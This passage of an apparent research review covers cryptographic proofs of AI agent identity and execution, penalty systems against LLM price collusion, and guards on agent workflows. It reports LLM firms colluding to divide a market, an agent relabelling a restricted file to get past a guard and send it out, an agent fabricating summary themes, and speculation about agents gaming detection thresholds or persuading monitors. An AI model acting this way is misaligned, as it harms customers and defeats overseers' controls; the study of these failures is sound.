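Data traffic rises more, because opening a MAGIQ session takes 89 kilobytes, compared with 2 for SAGA. The difference is mostly due to the length of signatures that resist quantum computers. Ten requests in the test added less than 6 kilobytes, so MAGIQ suits long sessions better than many short ones.

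### The lattice results of November 2026

MAGIQ is designed to withstand attacks by large quantum computers, which could break most signatures and key exchanges in use today. Its permissions and budgets depend on hash functions, and its identity signatures use XMSS, a scheme that is secure as long as its hash function is.

The encrypted connections use ML-KEM to agree on encryption keys and ML-DSA to authenticate the two ends. Both are standards from NIST, the US standards agency. They rely on a different kind of mathematics, based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers.

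On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had expected. Anthropic had shared its findings two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an expert panel. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack applies to lattices made of k structured blocks of size n. For a fixed k, its running time grows as n^O(log n), far slower than exponential growth.

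This attack is a limited concern for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, which keep n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k. The number of operations the attack needs rises steeply with k. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best previously known attacks need far fewer, but are still far from feasible.

NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a rushed change would be a greater risk than the attack. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. CIRG recommends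 continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

MAGIQ follows this advice in part. It uses the middle of three security levels for both standards. For key exchange, it combines ML-KEM with X25519, an older method based on elliptic curves. Its connection certificates use only ML-DSA.

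The attack exploits algebraic structure that hash functions don't have, so it doesn't seem to affect the part of MAGIQ that enforces policies. However, a future attack that broke the encrypted connections could let an attacker alter private messages as well as read them, because the agents use these connections to send each other the random values for their shared key. An attacker who read those values could compute the key and give altered messages valid tags. The attacker still couldn't forge Alice's signature or send more messages than she had allowed.

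Other recent discoveries may be more urgent. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not describe the findings. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work.

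Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the government's technical advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The agencies haven't confirmed this. If it is true, all of SAGA's public-key cryptography is compromised, because it uses such a curve. MAGIQ would lose the protection of X25519 but still have ML-KEM.

### Proving what an agent ran

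MAGIQ can show that a message came from someone with the agent's key, but not whether a language model or a person wrote it. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

VET is meant to make this kind of deception detectable. The adversary is the host, the person or company whose computers run the agent's software. A host could replace the model, change its inputs or invent its outputs. This is especially concerning when the host presents the agent as neutral, for instance as an arbitrator or a fund manager.

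Each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists the model and every tool the agent may use, and explains how to verify the output of each. In one example, a trading agent uses GPT-4o and a price feed. Its document gives the public key of a notary that vouches for exchanges with the model, and names a committee of seven that vouches for prices. It also identifies the code that turns the agent's text into web requests and the responses back into text. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so changing the model or adding a tool changes the ID.

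When the agent runs, the host records an execution trace. For each step, the trace contains the text the model produced, the tools it called, what it sent them and what they returned. The host attaches a proof for every call to the model or a tool. An output counts as authentic if it appears in a valid trace of that agent, either as text or as input to a tool.

To verify a trade, a person checks each proof using the method in the identity document. They also check that the steps fit together, meaning that the prices given to the model are the ones the price feed returned. Finally, they check that the trade appears in the trace.

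### Ways to prove a single step

VET accepts several kinds of proof. The table shows what each requires people to trust and how long a step takes compared with the same step without a proof. Grigor and colleagues measured the times for the proxy and for web proofs in tests of five commercial models, and roughly estimated the others.

| Method | What people must trust | Time compared with no proof |
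|---|---|---|
| **Trusted hardware that runs the model or tool** | The chip's maker and the chip's defences | 1 to 1.3 times |
| **Trusted hardware that relays requests** | The same, and the company that answers | 1 to 1.2 times |
| **Web proof** | The notary, and the company that answers | 1.2 to 1.8 times at first, 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd message |
| **Committee that repeats the computation** | An honest majority | One full run per member |
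| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The mathematics behind the proof | 100 to 10,000 times |

Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected area of a chip and signs a report identifying the program (remote attestation). It is fast enough for large models. But if a company offers its model only over the internet, that company would have to run the model on such hardware and publish the reports.

A host can avoid this requirement by putting a small relay program in trusted hardware. The relay forwards the agent's requests to the company and signs a record of the replies. It handles everything unencrypted, including the secret access key the host uses to pay for the model.

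Researchers have extracted secret keys from trusted hardware, and an attacker with a chip's signing key could sign false reports about what the chip ran. Programs can also leak secrets through side channels, such as how long an operation takes. An attacker who can only observe these leaks may be unable to change a computation but could still steal an access key from a relay. The danger is greater in VET than in many other uses because the suspected attacker may own the machine and have physical access to the chip. The same weaknesses affect the Airlock in proof-carrying contracts if the parties rely on remote attestation to check its software.

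Web proofs avoid showing secrets to a relay. The host and a notary jointly operate the host's end of an encrypted web connection. Each has only part of the connection's keys, so the host can't fabricate a reply without the notary's help, and the notary can't read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the host can later reveal selected parts while keeping its access key hidden. The company at the other end doesn't have to change anything.

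Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold. It was below that for all five models on the first message, but exceeded threefold for four of them by the 32nd. Each request to a model repeats the whole conversation so far, and the joint computation takes longer on longer text. Summarising older messages would reduce the computation time.

A host that colludes with the notary can fabricate any conversation. Splitting the notary's role among several organisations or running the notary in trusted hardware would make this harder. Trusted hardware made sessions about 12% slower in the tests. The notary's key in the example document uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if Valsorda is right, a host with enough resources might be able to forge the notary's signature without colluding.

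A web proof also shows only what the company's server sent. If the company quietly replaces GPT-4o with a cheaper model under the same name, the proof will still be valid.

A zero-knowledge proof could rule out that substitution, because it can show that a particular model produced the output while keeping the model's weights secret. It requires no trust in a chip or a notary, although some schemes need a trusted setup similar to Canetti and Fischlin's reference string. The obstacle is speed, since at the estimated slowdown a two-second computation would take between three minutes and five and a half hours.

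In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues judged that the method worked only for models up to about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They give a time of about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image classifier with 61,000 parameters. A web proof for one call to a model with eight billion parameters took about three seconds, including the call itself, but the comparison is crude because a web proof doesn't check the model's computation. The figures are a year old, and the technology may have improved considerably since.

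Even with that overhead, zero-knowledge proofs are practical for small programs. A firm could use one to show that it ran the rule "cooperate only with an exact copy of myself", since comparing two texts takes very little computation.

### When components have different weak points

Most agents need more than one kind of proof. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that gets market data through a relay in trusted hardware and uses web proofs for decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5. The market data is public, so a leak from the relay would matter little, but the calls to Claude include a secret access key and possibly a private prompt. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a relay, a small difference for an agent that trades only occasionally.

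VET's composition theorem describes how secure such a combination is. Let Adv(core) be the set of adversaries that cannot forge proofs for the model, and Adv(t) the set that cannot forge proofs for tool t. The proof for the whole agent is then secure against

Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(t₁) ∩ Adv(t₂) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means that an adversary must belong to every set. The whole agent therefore resists only the adversaries that every component resists.

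To see why, suppose someone accepts an output that the agent never produced. The steps in the trace fit together, so at least one must incorrectly record what a component returned, and its proof must be a forgery. An adversary in all the sets has only a negligible probability p of forging any one proof. With N proofs in the trace, the probability of at least one forgery is at most N × p, which is still negligible for a trace of reasonable length.

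In VeriTrade, an attacker who can break the trusted hardware but can't deceive the notary could feed the model invented prices. Claude's decision would be genuine and every proof would pass, but the agent would trade on false data. Adding another tool can create new weak points but can't remove existing ones.

This theorem is much narrower than Canetti's. It combines proofs about the parts of one agent and does not cover other protocols running at the same time. The formal model also has only one language model, which works step by step, so Grigor and colleagues leave teams of agents to future work.

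### Genuine, authorised and still harmful

Neither system can show that an action was wise or harmless. In the shared-server example, the proofs would correctly show that each agent had its owner's permission and made its own decision to grab capacity, but both firms would still be worse off.

MAGIQ's budgets limit how many messages an agent sends but not what the messages contain. One message is enough to leak a password, and an attacker who splits a harmful task between two models could also stay well within a budget. Similarly, VET's trace will be valid even if it records a model following instructions hidden in a web page.

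A host can also mislead people with genuine outputs. Suppose the host of a trading agent owns a coin, and the agent recommends buying it in 5% of runs. If the host runs the agent 20 times, the chance of at least one such recommendation is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The host can publish one such run with a valid proof and discard the others. It can also reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't yet show when a run took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers to prevent reuse. The host could also prevent selection by committing in advance to run the agent once at a fixed time, with a public record that would expose a missing result.

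Proof of identity can still help people assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Avizheh and colleagues give the example of a malicious agent that asks an innocent one to carry out part of an attack. They want the innocent agent's owner to be able to prove where the request came from, and the guarantees they list for MAGIQ include public proof of who sent each message.

The protocol may not prove which agent wrote a given request. The agent that starts a session signs its opening message, but later messages carry only a tag made with a key that both agents share, so either agent could have produced them. The hash chain shows how many messages each malicious agent sent but not what they contained, so a malicious agent's owner could claim that the other agent had invented the request. Requiring agents to sign every request would settle such disputes but make messages longer.

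## Public rules and penalties in a simulated market

Evidence of which agent did what is more useful when everyone knows in advance what consequences it will bring. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) proposes making public rules and penalties a main safeguard for groups of AI agents. A program separate from the agents would enforce the rules while the agents run, whatever models they use. The proposal builds on a broader plan by Google DeepMind researchers for economies of agents.

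Pierucci and colleagues expect training to remain important, but they don't think it is enough. A model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, or ignore its safety training when that training conflicts with a goal. Agents that seem aligned when tested alone may also start to collude after interacting for a while.

The argument uses a grammar of rules that Crawford and Ostrom developed for human institutions. In this grammar, a complete rule specifies who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't. The proposal adds a penalty for price fixing because training or prompting a model not to fix prices sets no consequence, so compliance depends only on the model's disposition.

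### The governance graph

A governance graph maps the states an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them. Each state can limit what the agent may do or reduce what it earns. Observable evidence triggers each move, which can carry a sanction, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again. Formally, the function δ: Q × Σ → Q gives an agent's next state from its current state and the latest signal, where Q is the set of states and Σ the set of signals.

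Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Their graph is meant to stop two firms from colluding in a simulated market.

| State | Consequence for the firm | Move after more evidence of collusion | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | None | Warning | Not needed |
| **Warning** | A public notice | Fined | The warning expires |
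| **Fined** | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | A higher fine, then Suspended | Several clean rounds, or a credit |
| **Suspended** | Must produce nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | None | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds in a row and can spend it to lower its fine by one level.

A public file called the manifest lists the states, moves and penalties. A program called the Oracle checks public market data for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds rather than a language model. Another program, the Controller, imposes the sanctions. It can make only the moves in the manifest, and it records each move in a log that nobody can rewrite. The firms' agents can still choose how much to produce.

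The simplest graph would have only two states, active and suspended. It would be easy to understand, but a firm with one odd price would get the same punishment as a long-running cartel. Adding states allows milder responses to minor violations, though it also requires more thresholds and creates more ways for the rules to go wrong.

### How two firms can divide a market

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The simulated market has two firms and two products. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. In the earlier study that the experiment replicates, the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total amount on sale.

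Firms 1 and 2 make q₁ and q₂ units of product A. Given the other firm's output, firm 1 earns the most when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2, and firm 2 when q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both equations hold when firm 1 makes about 47 units and firm 2 makes about 27. For product B, the quantities are reversed, so firm 1 makes about 27 units and firm 2 makes about 47. The experiment uses these outputs as its competitive benchmark, and neither firm can gain by changing its output alone.

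The firms earn more if each makes only the product that it can make cheaply.

| Per round | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm's output of its cheaper product** | 46.7 | 60 |
| **Firm's output of the other product** | 26.7 | 0 |
| **Price of each product** | $63.33 | $70 |
| **Profit of each firm** | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The two firms together gain $711 a round, while their customers lose about $889. Each firm has an incentive to cheat on the arrangement, as in any social dilemma. If firm 1 adds 20 units of B, the price of B falls to $60. Firm 1 makes an extra $200, and firm 2's profit falls from $1,800 to $1,200. But firms that meet repeatedly can resist cheating, because it may end the arrangement.

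### What the experiment found

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put a language model in charge of each firm and told it to maximise long-run profit. The models saw past prices, quantities and market shares and kept notes on their strategy, but could not message each other. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all fairly old by now, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

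The first condition had no governance. In the second, each prompt included a short constitution that banned collusion, market division and holding back output, with a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored. Breaking these rules had no consequences. In the third, the governance graph was in force, and every round the agents received a notice with both firms' status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

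The researchers measured how unevenly each firm split its output between the products and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both figures with the competitive benchmark and sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No governance | Constitution only | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs in tier 3 or 4** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
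| **Runs in tier 4** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average tier for all six pairs. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The constitution lowered the average for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Written rules can work much better in other settings. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports no violations in 384 runs of a delegated-work test that used a detailed prompt.

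It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. The notices also reminded agents of the rules every round, reported their progress and advised them to diversify across products, which is almost exactly what the tiers measure. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the feedback from that of the fines.

The tiers also don't measure what customers pay. In the earlier study, firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the demand given above, 85 units of each product would then be on sale at $57.50, below the competitive price, yet such a run would count as severe collusion. The pooled results don't include prices. They do include profits, which were 16% lower with the graph than without governance, but part of that drop may be the fines themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the graph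 made firms divide the market less, but weaker evidence that it helped customers.

How much agents collude depends on their instructions. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the competitive outcome. Agents with a longer horizon and a hint about the benefits of cooperation moved towards the best joint result, but this did not happen in larger groups where agents could see only the total of everyone's actions. Hiding individual firms' output might therefore reduce collusion without penalties. It would not help with only two firms, because each can subtract its own output from the total to work out the other's.

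### When a penalty deters

Pierucci and colleagues prove that if the sanction is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules, no agent gains by breaking them on its own. The proof assumes that every violation leads to a sanction, as did the contract in the shared-server example. The fine in that contract had to exceed 2, but it would have to exceed 4 if the enforcer noticed only half of all breaches.

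Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allow for imperfect detection. Suppose a firm earns π_C in a divided market and π_N under competition. If the Oracle catches the firm with probability p, and the firm then loses S, dividing the market is worth π_C − pS on average. Competing is at least as good if

pS ≥ π_C − π_N.

In words, the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from collusion.

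In the example above, the gain from collusion is $1,800 − $1,444, or about $356 a round. The lowest fine takes 35% of the round's profit, which is $630, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine in each round is at least 356/630, or 56%. That chance must be at least 26% for the middle fine of $1,350 and 20% for the highest fine of $1,800.

The gain and the penalty have to be compared over the same period. If the firms divide the market for five rounds before the Controller acts, each gains $1,778, which only a fine at the highest level would cancel. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average and was normally a warning, which carries no fine. An agent that expected to leave the market soon could keep most of its gains.

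### False accusations and missed collusion

Fines on innocent firms are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If the Oracle wrongly penalises a competing firm with probability f, competing is worth only π_N − fS, and the condition becomes

(p − f)S ≥ π_C − π_N.

With p at 50% and no false accusations, a penalty of $711 is enough in the example. If f rises to 10%, the penalty has to be $889. If the Oracle is as likely to accuse innocent firms as guilty ones, no penalty is large enough.

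Innocent firms could easily set off some of the Oracle's signals, for example by specialising in a product they have found a cheaper way to make, or by cutting output at the same time because the price of a shared material has risen. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false accusations rare and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion early on. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. These totals don't show how many sanctions were mistaken. A wrongly accused firm can regain good standing, which limits the harm, but it may have to make more of the product that is expensive for it to produce.

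The firms could also collude without changing their market shares. Suppose each gradually cuts its output to 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other. The price rises to $70, the same as in a fully divided market, and each firm earns $1,580 instead of $1,444. But the split between firms and products is almost the same as under competition, so the run would be in tier 0. The Oracle also has a signal for large simultaneous changes, but a gradual cut could avoid it. If p is zero for this form of collusion, no fine deters it. A detector that compared prices with costs might catch it, but it would need reliable cost data, which real firms have reason to misstate.

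Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they propose testing their institutions against agents that try to do so. Collusion is also harder to detect when the evidence is spread among several parties. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a professor's agent that received several requests about the professor's availability, each plausible on its own. It proposes that agents keep signed records of their conversations, which a monitor could inspect together.

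### Agents for whom a fine is no real loss

A penalty deters only if it matters to whoever makes the decision. Pierucci and colleagues note that aggressive agents may accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. According to a published notice from the experiment, one GPT-5 Mini firm had already paid $3,028 in penalties by round 25 and faced a penalty rate of 100% of its profits, but it had no current run of clean rounds. A firm without assets has even less to lose. An agent that can return under a new name can escape a suspension, unless a registry like MAGIQ's links it to its owner.

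A more basic difficulty is that fines may not deter an agent that secretly wants something other than profit. If it wanted to copy itself to another company's servers, for example, a fine of a month's profit might not change its plans. Pierucci and colleagues worry about such hidden goals, but they argue that agents could keep any internal goals they like as long as the institution makes bad behaviour unprofitable.

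Suspension can still work on such an agent because it removes the ability to act, but only if it comes before the harm. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) calls this kind of limit prevention, as opposed to deterrence, which works only through agents' dispositions. Prevention, such as the Airlock, suits irreversible harms. Fines better suit cases like the Cournot market, where each action is legitimate on its own and only a pattern over several rounds is suspicious.

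### Who writes and amends the rules

The researchers wrote the rules for the experiment themselves. They tried a small set of candidates, kept those that reduced severe market division, checked the best on a second family of models, and fixed the rules before the final runs. This is a sensible way to tune an experiment, but in a real market the firms, their customers and the regulator would disagree about what counts as a violation, and a large firm might lobby for thresholds that a growing rival would cross.

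The experiment's log includes a hash of the public manifest, so an auditor can confirm which version was in force and detect a secret change. The hash does not specify who may amend the manifest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave rules for safe amendments to future work, and *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* leaves open who defines the policies and the consequences of breaking them.

Other proposals reserve these decisions for people. In *AgentCity* (2026), human adjudicators set the limits, such as a default of 40 tool calls per agent on each task. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that legitimate human authority must decide a group's objectives and acceptable risks. Both proposals rule out agents writing their own rules, but they leave open which people should have authority when the agents belong to rival companies or harm outsiders.

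In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the AI governance specialist Séb Krier points out that a designer can add a checker or tighten a permission much faster than a developer can retrain a model. This speed makes it easier to close a loophole, such as the gradual cut in output, once someone finds it, but it also leaves the people affected less time to object to a bad rule.

### Institutions and aligned agents

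*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a workshop poster by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues for institutions in its title. Krier's main argument for the same position is that nobody can guarantee that every agent will behave well. As training gets cheaper, some organisations will be careless and others will build malicious agents on purpose. Companies don't rely only on their employees' good character, and Krier thinks those who deploy agents shouldn't rely only on the agents' good behaviour.

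Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a governance graph scales better than checking whether each pair of agents is safe together. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the group's size. They say a governance graph needs checking only once, after which the work of monitoring grows in proportion to the number of agents. This probably understates the work, because collusion happens between agents and a monitor may have to compare agents' behaviour as well as track each one.

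*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tests how much a single rule can change the outcome of a game. Three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to give towards a shared target. If they fall short, the rule determines who is eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, five rules and 228 combinations of resources and targets. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The table gives that share for three of the models and three of the rules.

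| | Poorest agent goes first | Richest agent goes first | Nobody goes until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 48% | 9% | 41% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 71% | 37% | 23% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 46% | 58% | 0% |

The wording of a rule also made a difference. In one-round games under the rule that eliminates the poorest agent, GPT-5.1 agents let a poorest agent go 81% of the time when the rule named the target and 22% when it did not, although the payoffs were identical. When the rule did not name the target, the figure rose to 65% over three rounds, as agents worked out the hidden rule from who had been eliminated.

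These results also undermine the claim that a graph needs checking only once. Eliminating the richest agent first was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a rule that works for one group of agents can fail when the model changes. Chen recommends testing again after any change to the models, the resources or the rules.

Those who stress alignment can also point to behaviour that no institution observes, such as the hidden lack of effort that led Huang and colleagues to call for prosocial agents. Huang and Jin co-wrote both *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* and the workshop poster, so the two positions are compatible. The disagreement is mostly about how much to expect from each safeguard alone.

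Institutions also need trustworthy enforcers. The Oracle in the Cournot market is a simple program, but deciding whether a message is misleading requires judgement, so a language model would probably have to do it. A capable agent might then persuade this monitor to ignore a violation. Krier replies that designers can limit the agent's means of persuasion, for instance by letting it send the monitor only a yes or no. They can also use several different models as monitors, so that the same trick is less likely to work on all of them. But a monitor needs more than a yes or no to judge a complicated case, and reading the whole exchange would expose it to persuasion again.

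Krier accepts that aligned models remain necessary. Much of the compliance with human institutions comes from conscience and concern for reputation, so enforcers can concentrate on a minority of offenders. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents have reliable equivalents and conclude that compliance must come entirely from formal penalties. That doubt is also a reason to give agents better motives. If nearly every agent in a market looks for gaps in the rules, the designer has to find each gap first, and enforcers can no longer concentrate on a few offenders.

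## Checks and divided duties inside an AI workflow

A company can also set rules for the agents inside its own workflows, where it controls what each agent sees and can put a guard between an agent's decision and its effect. In the POLIS study, Abdullah X compared written rules to guards over 5,280 short simulated tasks.

### A restricted file and a better specialist

In the main experiment, a company called Alpha has a restricted file and a task that needs a specialist. Alpha's planning agent can give the work to Alpha's own specialist or to a more valuable one at another company, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval, or after the planner has removed its sensitive content, if the file's permission explicitly allows this. The planner chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as delegating, transforming the file, asking for approval or refusing, and has at most six steps.

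Using Beta's specialist earns 10 points, or 9 with approval. Keeping the work inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points depending on the episode, so the temptation to break the rule varies. X ran 384 episodes under each of six arrangements, using four mostly small models.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Task finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
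| **Short written rule** | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| **Detailed written rule** | 0 | 95.1% |
| **Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission** | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| **Guard that reads the file's current label** | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| **Guard that reads the file's original permission** | 0 | 95.6% |

The planners without a rule had not been told about the restriction, so their 46 violations were not disobedience. The violations show how often planners chose Beta without being told to avoid it, which ranged from 0% of episodes when internal work paid 10 to 20.8% when it paid 2.

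### Two ways to reach zero

No planner attempted a violation under the detailed written rule. Under the guard that read the original permission, planners attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. A block did not end the episode, and in 44 of the 51 the planner then finished the task in a permitted way. The other seven ended with the task unfinished.

The written rule works only if the model follows it. When X phrased the same tasks in three equivalent ways, violations under the detailed rule rose to 1.7%, while the guard that read the original permission still let none through. A company that counted only completed violations would not notice this difference or learn that its planners would break the rule if the guard failed.

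The 51 attempts don't show that guards make agents less willing to follow rules. The instructions said that a planner would keep control after a denial, so an attempt used up little more than one of its six steps. Neither count of zero violations rules them out, because with none in 384 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Why a guard is only as sound as its record

All 22 violations under the label-reading guard came from scenarios in which an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could switch its label to "allowed" while the original restriction still applied. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the label blocked the transfer, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. Its instructions did not suggest looking for a loophole. DeepSeek committed 18 of the violations and Mistral Small 4 committed the other four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model,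 also broke the rule under this guard in 25% of episodes in a smaller test limited to high-conflict cases.

The guard worked as X had designed it. Suppose a guard allows every action in R, the set its record lists as permitted, and let P be the set of actions that really are permitted. A violation gets through whenever the agent takes an action that is in R but not in P, so the guard is sound only if R ⊆ P remains true after every step the agent can take. Relabelling added the transfer to R but not to P. The guard allowed both steps, which together broke the rule. The guard that read the original permission extended R only after an approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content, either of which also extended P.

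A record that agents can't change may still leave out important facts. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, gave AI office assistants requests that looked harmless but would break company policy if carried out. In one, a user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with an engineer, but the folder contains an innocently named file that only managers and human resources staff may see.

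Five models broke policy in 95.3% of such runs. Written rules lowered this only to 40.7%, because the models still didn't know which files were restricted. A guard with access to the company's records would have blocked 267 of the 304 violations in the experiment without written rules, and wrongly blocked five permitted runs. Wu and Gong prove that such a guard makes no mistakes if its records are complete and its rules are correct. Here the records were complete, and Wu and Gong attribute the guard's errors to cases that its rules did not cover.

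### How far the POLIS results extend

A written rule got a perfect score in POLIS, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion did not reliably improve results in the simulated market. One likely reason is that planners in POLIS lost little by complying. A planner that asked for approval got 9 points instead of 10, whereas the firms had to give up much of their gain from dividing the market.

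Compliance also varies widely between models given the same rules, from 43.5% to 89.5% in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026). Mentioning a penalty sometimes reduced compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule when it came with no penalty or a large one, but obeyed only 34% of the time when the penalty was small, perhaps because it then treated the rule as optional for anyone willing to accept the penalty.

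X's experiment can't settle whether written rules are better than guards in general. Planners given the detailed rule were told that relabelling a file does not lift its restriction. Planners facing the label-reading guard were not told this, but were told which label the guard would check. A fairer test would give planners the same information in both cases. A company could use both, with the written rule to reduce attempted violations and the guard to stop the rest, but X did not test that combination.

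The main experiment also involved less interaction than its three roles suggest. One model, the planner, made all the choices, and each episode ended as soon as it delegated to a suitable specialist. Agents that can write their own messages and code would have many more ways to get around a guard.

In a separate POLIS experiment, four agents acted at once and shared 100 units of computing, of which no agent could get more than 30. Telling the agents about this cap led more of those that needed less than 30 to ask for exactly 30. The number rose from 0 to 7 of 256 requests when agents served only their own principals, and from 2 to 16 when they were meant to maximise everyone's welfare. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both numbers to zero. The effect was small, but it shows that publishing a limit can encourage agents to ask for all of it.

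### Roles that see different information

A guard like those in POLIS needs a rule that a program can check. It is harder to write such a rule for whether a report is accurate and well argued, so companies often ask a second person to review it. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that applies this idea to AI agents. Its premise is that human institutions produce reliable work from unreliable people by dividing duties and controlling who sees what.

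The system has seven roles, all running on Claude 4.5 models. Three of them write and check the text.

| Role | Task | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Composer** | Writes the draft | Sources, assignment and earlier feedback |
| **Corroborator** | Checks every claim against the sources | Sources, assignment and draft |
| **Critic** | Scores the draft from 0 to 100 | Assignment and draft, but no sources |

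The other four clarify the user's request, route the work, organise documents and shorten long message histories.

The Corroborator returns a draft to the Composer if any claim lacks support. Otherwise the draft goes to the Critic, which returns it if it scores too low, usually below 85. The Critic can't see the sources because a reviewer who knows the evidence may not notice that the text fails to present it. Waites enforces this by leaving out the software function the Critic would need to find the sources, so no instruction or argument can get the Critic to open them.

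### What 474 projects showed

Waites ran 474 small writing projects, of which 327 finished, at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator judged 381 of 733 documents (52%) to be "fabricated", meaning that at least one claim lacked support in the sources. Nobody independently checked how many of these verdicts were right. Waites interprets the nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, though a coin flip would produce about the same split.

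The second observation comes from a task the system couldn't do honestly. The Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research, but its only source was a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets. It invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. On its second attempt, it pointed out the problem and asked for clarification. The Corroborator labelled this response fabricated too, although it contained no summary to check, which suggests that the 52% figure includes some honest documents. The third attempt listed the papers accurately, and the Critic gave it a score of 28. On the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a summary and proposed four alternatives. That response scored 85, and a more developed version scored 92.

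Waites argues that the structure produced this refusal, and that nobody had instructed or individually rewarded it. But the Composer's standing instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic's high scores were a reward of sorts. The feedback probably helped, since the first draft broke those instructions and later ones did not, but a single agent told to check its own work might have reached the same result.

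There was no comparison group to test this. Scores rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts in the 98 projects with complete records, but the system's own Critic assigned them. The process also repeats until a score is high enough, so random variation alone would make final scores higher than first ones. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. Waites acknowledges these limits and proposes comparing the system with a single agent and with a version in which the Critic is only told not to look at sources. For now, the projects show that such a workflow is feasible and cheap, but not that dividing the roles makes it more reliable.

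### When every role runs on the same model

Separation of duty, a long-standing principle in computer security, requires more than one participant for a sensitive task. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) stress in *AuthorityLens* that adding an agent achieves this only if the first agent can't finish without it. If the new agent can do the whole task alone, two agents could misuse the same power.

Waites's system passes this test because the Composer can't get a draft accepted on its own. But a second participant is useful only if it sometimes objects when the first is wrong. Copies of one model tend to fail together, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

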